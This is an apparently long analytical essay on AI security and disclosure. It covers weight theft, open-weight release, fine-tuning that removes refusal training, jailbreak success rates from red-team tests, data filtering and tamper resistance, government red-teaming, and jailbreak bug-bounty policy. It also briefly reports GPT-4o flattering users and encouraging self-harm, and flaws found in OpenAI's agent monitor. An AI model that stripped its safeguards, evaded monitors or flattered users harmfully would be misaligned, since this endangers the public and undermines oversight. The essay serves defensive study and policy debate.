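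### How long secrecy lasts

Nobody knows the true chance of theft. If a developer had a 10% chance of losing its weights each year, the chance that they were still secret after *t* years would be 0.9^*t*, or about 95% after six months and 73% after three years. The table shows the result for other yearly risks, and for a group of five developers with similar models whose losses are independent.

| Yearly chance of loss | Still secret after six months | After one year | After three years |
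|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 73% |
| 30% | 84% | 70% | 34% |
| 10% at each of five developers, none lost | 77% | 59% | 21% |

The last row matters most to the public, because one stolen model can be enough to cause harm. Excellent security at one developer helps little if a rival is careless with an equally dangerous model.

On these figures, secrecy is useful as a temporary safeguard. Suppose open-weight models catch up after six months. At a 10% yearly risk, one developer's weights would have a 95% chance of staying secret until then, and afterwards a thief would gain much less from stealing them. Cutting the yearly risk to 2% would raise that chance only to 99%. Better security matters far more for an ability that open models won't have for years, since over three years the same cut raises the chance from 73% to 94%.

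The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do with it. In six months, companies with early access to a model like Mythos 5 can find and fix many flaws in their own software. Six months helps much less against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. So secrecy can provide a useful delay, but relying on it permanently would work only if no developer ever lost its weights and nobody else ever built an equivalent model.

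### The four questions applied to weights

How likely weights are to leak depends mostly on how many people hold a copy. If a developer shares them with outside researchers or customers, they may be public within days. Weights kept on the developer's own guarded machines are harder to steal than a system prompt or a research idea, but a leading state could probably still steal them.

The weights are the most valuable secret around a closed model, because an attacker who gets them has the model itself. The consequences of a theft also depend on who the attacker is. An intelligence agency that spent a fortune on stealing the weights has good reason to keep them to itself, while a careless employee or a teenage hacker may post them publicly. The first three of RAND's five security levels may therefore do more to prevent misuse by ordinary criminals than the last two, which are meant to stop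 more capable thieves.

A developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights. It can train another model over several months and change its filters in case the thief uses the weights to prepare jailbreaks, but the stolen copy keeps all its abilities.

Little protection remains after weights are stolen. Refusal training is the only safeguard that goes with them, and it lasts only until somebody removes it by tampering. The thief still needs enough hardware to run the model, which may stop a lone amateur from using a very large one at a useful speed, but it won't stop anyone who can rent a few machines.

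## Open-weight models: which safeguards work when nothing is secret

When a developer releases an open-weight model, everyone gets the weights that a thief would get by stealing a closed one. Open release therefore tests whether a model's safeguards meet the requirement Kerckhoffs set for army ciphers, which was that they stay secure even if the enemy captures the system.

Full disclosure is a harder test for a model's safeguards than for a cipher, because a downloaded model has no secret key. A hospital's security team and a criminal have exactly the same file, and nothing in it can reliably distinguish one user from the other. The only safeguards that might still work are those that apply to everyone, either because the model lacks a dangerous ability or because adding it would take too many resources.

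### Why filters and refusal training fail

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out any filter released with it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) still consider such filters valuable. Criminals won't use them, but a company that wants to prevent misuse on its own website will.

A model's trained refusals are built into its weights, but further training, the best-known form of tampering, can easily remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that most safeguards added at the end of training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps of tampering, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The paper explains this by quoting earlier research, which found that late training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without changing them,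 so the model keeps the knowledge it was trained to withhold.

Most people who want an unguarded model don't have to modify one themselves because, according to Casper and colleagues, others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls such models "abliterated". Some of the harm is well documented. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

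Tampering doesn't require open weights, because some developers let customers fine-tune closed models. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems for weaknesses, used fine-tuning to strip the safeguards from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, much as it did with an open DeepSeek model. But those companies could inspect the training data that customers upload, or close the fine-tuning service.

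Developers of closed models can also withdraw a bad model. After an April 2025 update, outsiders found that OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned everyone to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its larger open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

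### What the FAR.AI tests measured

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks that needed no special expertise succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. They took between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours of an attacker's time. The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, whereas some jailbreaks had badly damaged Claude Opus 4's answers to science questions.

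Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did no better in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under attack.

The tests show that both models had weak safeguards that an attacker could have beaten even if the weights had been secret, so these figures don't measure the effect of publishing weights. FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own hosted service and never used the downloadable weights. The attack on Kimi used only text and didn't involve retraining the model. If an attack already succeeds 98% of the time on the hosted service, publishing the weights can raise its success rate by at most two percentage points.

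Closed models can be weak too. In July, FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading closed models, and the estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) differ by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak.

Publishing a model's weights limits the safeguards its developer can add later. DeepSeek could add a good filter to its own service, but not to the copies on other people's machines.

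One of the three attacks complicates the argument that models should be released openly because outsiders will find flaws. Somebody had posted the attack on social media for use against the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. An outsider had found the flaw and made it public, but DeepSeek either had not tried to fix it or had tried and failed.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

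Further training can't revive an ability the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by removing text about dangerous biology from a large collection of documents and training several models from scratch on the rest. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers filtered the documents in two stages, much as developers filter live traffic. A program first searched for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 specialist documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks and were kept. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it rated dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage. These documents made up 8.4%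 of the main training data and included a lot of harmless text about biology.

The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best earlier defences had withstood.

The 300 million tokens used for tampering equal only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training on that much text takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single modern AI chip can finish in a day. The computing required therefore offers hardly any protection. The main obstacle is finding and preparing hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text, which is easier for a state laboratory than for a lone amateur.

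The test was also fairly undemanding. The researchers used harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology. Guessing gets a quarter of these right, and they stopped training once a model could get half right. The test therefore doesn't show how well filtering works on a model that would otherwise have mastered the subject.

The biggest limitation of filtering is that filtered models could still use information they had never learned when someone put it in the prompt or connected them to a search tool that found it. A second defence helped against this, but nothing the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied it with documents.

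Later results are mixed. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering data makes a more durable safeguard when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets niche scientific topics or tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. One attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to say why some attempts work and others fail.

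Hacking is a difficult case because attacking a program takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. Moonshot nevertheless said it had cut the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro when it announced the model in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security material mixed in with general data and coding tasks. For the open release, it removed the security material and kept the rest.

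Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without that material. Each version had three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working attack. The version trained with the material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version, trained without it, succeeded on 81.0%.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that few developers publish, but the effect is small. If the three attempts were independent, the success rate of a single attempt fell from about 54% to 43%, and an attacker could make up the difference with two more tries. It might take more than two, because attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason. The model can still break into four-fifths of its targets, which makes it a capable hacking tool, at least on a test that supplies the source code and a hint.

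### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach leaves the knowledge in place and tries to make the weights hard to retrain. In outline, the developer simulates an attacker during training and looks for weights θ that minimise

U(θ) − λ · H(T(θ))

Here *U* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *T*(θ) is the weights after simulated tampering, *H* is the tampered model's error on harmful tasks, and λ sets how much the developer values tamper resistance relative to usefulness. A model that scores well is good at ordinary tasks and remains bad at harmful ones after someone tries to retrain it.

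The best-known method of this kind is called TAR. O'Brien and colleagues summarise later evaluations by two groups, which found that TAR resisted further training poorly, made models write less fluently and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own experiments because it was also expensive and unreliable. A likely weakness is that *T* covers only the tampering that the developer thought to simulate. Someone who has downloaded the weights can try other settings, in private and as often as they like.

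O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, the method that had done best in an earlier comparison. Circuit breaking trains a model to produce scrambled activations on harmful text and its usual activations on harmless text. It suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering but failed much sooner under tampering. However, circuit breaking helped when somebody supplied dangerous information in the prompt, and filtering did not, so the two methods are worth combining.

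The outlook had hardly improved by March 2026. Casper and colleagues list tamper resistance as an open problem, and say that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most hope to make tampering burdensome.

Even making tampering more expensive is less useful than it sounds. Suppose a new defence raises the cost of tampering from $100 to $10,000. Most amateurs would give up, but one person willing to spend $10,000 could tamper with the model and post the result for everyone else. The defence therefore has to deter the most determined person who might share a tampered copy, which is much harder than deterring a typical user.

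### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

If no safeguard can be trusted to survive, a developer can estimate how much damage the model could do without any. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025, before the company released gpt-oss. They took the attacker's role and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking-competition challenges.

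The altered gpt-oss was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not greatly extend what such models could do. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these findings.

The right way to test an open-weight model is to remove its refusal training first. The test then doesn't rely on secrecy or good behaviour, and weaknesses in the refusal training can't distort the result. The test helps developers decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safe, and it can stop being reassuring in several ways.

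The first is that models improve. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. Open models then trailed closed ones by six to twelve months, so an honest worst-case test might have produced the opposite result within a year or so.

A developer can avoid that answer by comparing its model with other models instead of a fixed limit. According to Maier, Moonshot defended its release of K3.1 Pro by arguing that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule only delays when a dangerous ability becomes freely available. If a closed model that can take down a power grid is released in January, the rule lets Moonshot release the weights of an equally capable model in April.

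Comparing a model with earlier open releases has a similar flaw. If each new model is allowed to be 3% more dangerous than the last, the danger can rise by 34% over ten releases, even though no single developer increased it much.

How one compares open models with closed ones also matters. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and the UK AI Security Institute examined Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It did worse still on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

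However, the closed models had their safeguards switched off for the comparison, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop attacks, so K3, though weaker, may be more useful to someone whom Anthropic's filter would block. K3 finished the simulated attack at least once, and the agencies, quoted by TechInformed, judged it able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had initial access. This is an upper estimate because the simulation had no defenders to interrupt the attack, but many small businesses have no defenders either.

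People can add new tools and instructions to a model after its release without changing its weights. A model that was harmless in 2025 may become more capable with a search tool or a set of instructions that somebody writes in 2027. The developer has to guess at such improvements before release, and a small company is unlikely to guess as well as OpenAI.

A developer that is unsure whether releasing a model's weights is safe can at least delay the release. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service and promised the weights within eleven days, by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Eleven days is not long to discover how people will misuse a model, but the company can still decide to withhold the weights during that time. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a systematic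 approach, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

### The 2026 open letter and its critics

All this matters less if open release makes the world safer in other ways, as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) claims. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others published the letter on 24 July, when the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 organisations eventually signed it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, though both mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic didn't.

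Much of the letter is about economics. A company that downloads a model can adapt it, keep its data in-house and avoid depending on one supplier. This is the strongest part of the letter's case, and hardly anyone disputed it.

The letter then makes three arguments about safety. Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use. And relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since somebody can break into them and they can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice. The letter admits that release is hard to reverse, but cites the history of open-source software to argue that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity".

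Good evidence supports the first argument. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Angell and colleagues' study of attack transfer depended on public weights, and O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models so that others can study them. But these researchers mostly produce general knowledge, which helps whoever trains the next model, while any weakness they find in a model already released stays in it.

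The argument that open models help defenders is harder to assess. Moonshot also makes it, citing teams that maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. A hospital could run an open model on its own machines to search its systems for flaws, without telling an outside company what it found or having a filter mistake the work for an attack. Attackers can run the same search, so the outcome depends on whether the hospital installs its fixes before an attacker uses the flaws, and hospitals are often slow to update their software.

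Biology looks worse for defenders. In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* likewise argues that attackers generally have the advantage.

Amodei's position was milder than many of his opponents assumed. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban, and asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claims about safeguards and defence, and thought testing should settle them.

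Both sides had money at stake. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his scornful commentary *AI #179 Part 2*, answers that firms like Nvidia want models to be free because those firms sell what people need to run them. Both suspicions are probably fair, but they aren't evidence about whether a downloaded model can help someone make a pathogen.

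The letter's argument from open-source software is its weakest. The letter is right that closed systems aren't safe by default, as the FAR.AI leaderboard shows. But open-source programs can be secure because their passwords and keys stay secret and their flaws can be repaired. An open-weight model has no such secrets, and people who already have copies need never install a repair.

### Whether a highly capable model can be safe with nothing secret

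A model can be safe under full disclosure if it isn't capable of much harm, and gpt-oss seems to have met that standard in 2025. Models that are very capable in general are harder to make safe this way, because two of the possible safeguards get weaker as ability grows.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one safeguard that can work when nothing is secret. A small model trained without any virology may make little use of a virology paper. A much stronger model could read fifty papers and work out what they leave out. Filtering may therefore work best on weaker models, which need it least, although nobody has yet run the Deep Ignorance experiment on a leading model.

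Removing harmful skills also depends on how well they can be separated from harmless ones. A developer can remove most of a model's knowledge of virology and still have a model that is excellent at programming. Hacking can't be removed as cleanly, as Moonshot found, and a model that is good at long, complicated tasks will also be good at harmful tasks of that kind.

Safety could also come from outside the model. Publishing an open model would be much less dangerous if everyone had already patched the flaws it can find. Mowshowitz thinks open models will probably match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos within a year, and that the only realistic responses are to fix enough software in time or live with the damage. He considers making the open models themselves safe hopeless. On the present evidence, that is a reasonable conclusion about hacking, but it is too strong for dangers that depend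 on a narrow body of knowledge, where filtering has had some success.

A developer could also publish most of a model and withhold the dangerous part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called GRAM that puts particular kinds of dangerous knowledge into separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. Anthropic, whose staff worked on GRAM with the company AE Studio, presents it as an improvement on data filtering, a "blunt instrument" that requires a separate training run for every version of a model. With GRAM, a developer could give a vetted laboratory the version with virology knowledge and everyone else the version without it.

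Amodei mentioned this research as a promising way to make open models safer. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the full model only through its own service. The early results come partly from very small models, including one with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, so it is too soon to say whether the method works on frontier models.

AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* compares GRAM with a simpler method, fine-tuning a filtered model to restore the missing knowledge, and calls the simpler method competitive. If a developer can restore the knowledge this way, so can anyone else who has the right documents.

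Withholding a module from an open release would make the safeguard depend on secrecy again. The module should be easier to guard than a whole model's weights, because it would be smaller and fewer people would need it. But the developer could not cancel a stolen module, just as it could not cancel stolen weights, and anyone who obtained the module could add it to the public model.

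## Partial disclosure to testers, regulators and researchers

A developer that leaves a dangerous module out of a public release can still give it to a vetted laboratory. It can share most other secrets selectively too, so it has more options than publishing something or hiding it from everyone. Four arrangements are common:

| Arrangement | Who gets the details | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
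| Full disclosure | Everyone | At once | The release of gpt-oss-safeguard's weights |
| Coordinated disclosure | The developer, then everyone | After a fix or an agreed period | The attack on HAWK |
| Access for vetted testers | A few approved people | Often before launch | Government tests of Claude's filters |
| Published claims, withheld evidence | A few insiders, while the public reads the conclusions | Possibly never | The public summary of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards |

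Giving testers access is meant to provide outside review without helping attackers. Each person given access adds some risk of a leak, as with the French army's code dictionary, but testers can learn a lot about a safeguard without keeping a copy of it.

### What government testers found in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, see much more of their safeguards than customers can. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, for its work on biological misuse, AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy on such misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans and, at times, individual safeguards, so that AISI could test one component at a time.

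The work began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by fixing parts of the product, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further. Some of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. Studying a filter's weights would not reveal such errors, because the text never reached the filter.

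CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand the system's architecture before it attacked the released product. It found two software flaws and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then it found a way past those protections. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

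Anthropic shared at least as much. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that both institutes could test models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. They also received details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, lists of specific prohibited requests and the filters' scores, which would be very useful to an attacker.

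The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak. Such a change is about the best result outside review of a learned filter can produce.

It is harder to say whether the extra access exposed flaws that ordinary outside testing had missed. OpenAI believes that some of the failures would have been "much more difficult" for malicious users to find without it. That is plausible, and OpenAI had also run more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards. But neither company compares the institutes' findings with those of equally skilled testers who had only ordinary access. AISI's testers are unusually skilled, and in 2026 they beat both companies' filters using only the filters' block-or-allow decisions, so some of what they found in 2025 may be due to their skill.

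A fairly simple comparison could measure how much access to internal documents helps testers find flaws. Two equally skilled teams would work for the same number of hours, one with the documents and one without. If the first team found 12 flaws, the second found 10, and 6 were on both lists, the access would have exposed 6 flaws that the second team missed.

The overlap would also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, since it found 10. The two teams together found 16, which leaves about 4. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

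The extra access also makes a safeguard look weaker than it is in practice. By the end of the 2025 work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks on OpenAI's full system, and it triggered many moderation flags while developing them. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker's account before the attacks were finished.

Most of this information comes from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had "non-public tooling and safeguard details", but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. CAISI does the same. OpenAI's post is even the source for AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger.

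The access is also voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* identifies the model as Mythos 5.1, which only selected US organisations could use. AISI can still find problems in a later review, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

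In an answer to an MP on 3 December, Chris Elmore, a British minister, said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He may have meant most of them, but an MP who read only this answer would not learn that there had been an exception.

### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Government testers know whom to contact when they find a flaw, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that other people often don't. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a non-profit that does AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

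Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay people for finding flaws related to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Researchers can't be sure they are allowed to warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

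Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". The companies can answer that a criminal could use a jailbreak published before the fix. They could add that fixes to a filter are often partial, so an old jailbreak may help someone find a new one. These are reasons to keep the exact input private, but they hardly justify permanently hiding that the flaw existed.

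Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Each developer should publish how it grades severity, in enough detail for an outside biologist or security expert to apply. Ideally, researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a developer that overruled the expert would have to count the case in published statistics.
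- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with each other. Several of them already have an agreement to do so through the Frontier Model Forum.

In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports from anyone it had vetted, grade them, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers contribute to, and report how long each developer took to fix its models. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC,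 although developers don't have to respond to the reports.

Figures on how long jailbreaks take to fix would be useful even to people who disagree with the rest of the plan. Developers have most of this evidence but publish little of it, so outsiders can't tell whether fixing one jailbreak makes the next one harder to find.

### Why software's timetable fits jailbreaks poorly

A researcher who finds a software flaw typically reports it to the company privately, waits up to a few months and then publishes. The deadline stops the company from ignoring the report, and by then most users should have the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the AI field to return to this custom, but it is harder to apply to jailbreaks for two reasons.

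One difficulty is that the same jailbreak can work on many companies' models, as the transfer studies found. If each of five developers has an 80% chance of finishing its fix within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all five finish in time is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Waiting for the slowest lets one careless company delay publication indefinitely, but publishing on day 90 lets criminals use the jailbreak on whichever models are still vulnerable. CERT/CC has long dealt with the same difficulty in software, so a clearinghouse could manage it to some extent. It could do much less about downloaded open-weight models, because the copies will never all have the fix.

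A filter may also never get a complete fix. Google gives this as its reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides could be right, since blocking a known class quickly doesn't reveal which other classes exist. But Google's argument is a poor reason to refuse reports, because a developer needs to hear about flaws sooner if they take a long time to repair.

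The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a better argument for publishing different facts at different times. On a fixed date, the public could learn that a jailbreak exists, how serious it is, which models it affects and whether it still works. The exact input could stay private while it is dangerous. The narrower NDAs that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would allow something close to this.

But a clearinghouse would create a new secret, a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model. It would hold some of them for a long time, and anyone who broke in could steal them all at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't discuss this danger. The clearinghouse could reduce it by deleting jailbreaks that no longer work and giving each developer only those that affect its own models.

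### The export control on Claude Fable 5

A reported jailbreak led the US government to place temporary export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026. According to Fortune, the jailbreak had exposed Mythos's hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the effect of the controls as the government "shutting down access" to Fable 5 within days of its launch. Fable 5 seems to have returned on 1 July, with a safety margin built into its filter.

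One account describes exposing the abilities of Mythos, which sounds more alarming than the "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. The two descriptions are compatible, because a jailbreak that works on only a few kinds of request may still get expert help with those.

Anthropic became more open afterwards. It set up a channel where anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA. It doesn't pay for these reports, but researchers can warn other affected developers and can publish their findings once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

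Anthropic did not open its programme for biological and other mass-casualty weapons in the same way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. They may be right about the timing, but safety is also a reason to treat biology differently. Defending against a pathogen takes much longer than repairing software, so a published biology jailbreak may do more lasting harm. That is a good reason to withhold the jailbreak input for longer, but not to forbid a researcher from warning another developer.

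Outsiders could check very little of the case for the government's action. They could see that the service had stopped and later returned, read the new filter's rules, and try the filter. But they could not judge whether the government had overreacted without the jailbreak, or at least a graded description of it. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both find jailbreaks professionally, still called this one "alleged".

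The government or Anthropic could have made the decision to suspend Fable 5 easier to judge without publishing anything an attacker could use. Outsiders mainly needed to know how many kinds of task the jailbreak worked on, how easily someone could repeat it, and whether models already on sale would give the same help. The last point matters most, because the suspension achieved little if a competitor's model gave the same help without a jailbreak.

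### Evaluators who work inside the companies

By autumn 2026, developers were giving some evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, were getting access similar to an employee's. The French technology site Clubic put the number of METR staff at six, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could not veto their reports.

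Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether any finding depends significantly on what was removed.

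Under the earlier, stricter terms, Anthropic could veto or redact any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered its August risk report, but it made no redactions. By contrast, METR's first big assessment under the new terms lost most of its best evidence. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the internal risk report, whereas the evaluators inside the company saw much more that Anthropic wanted to keep private. Better access can therefore lead to a report with more gaps.

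OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. A delay can be useful if it gives the company time to repair a flaw, and is harder to justify if the finding is only embarrassing.

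Access of this kind turns up flaws in safeguards. The news site Bot Mutiny, which published *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), also covered a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents, as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this. One argument for letting evaluators stay longer is that they could check whether the flaws they report have been fixed.

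### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The gaps are clearest in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It covers how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research. METR's team spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data.

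METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Some of the evidence is public. On Anthropic's version of a general benchmark index, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

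Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see that the benchmark evidence alone fits a wide range of answers, but they have to trust METR that the rest of the evidence points to about two.

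The reason Anthropic gave, according to METR, was that the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. This is a coherent safety argument, because if AI-driven research is advancing dangerously fast, publishing details of how it works could speed it up elsewhere. But a company would also want to keep such details secret for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without seeing what Anthropic removed.

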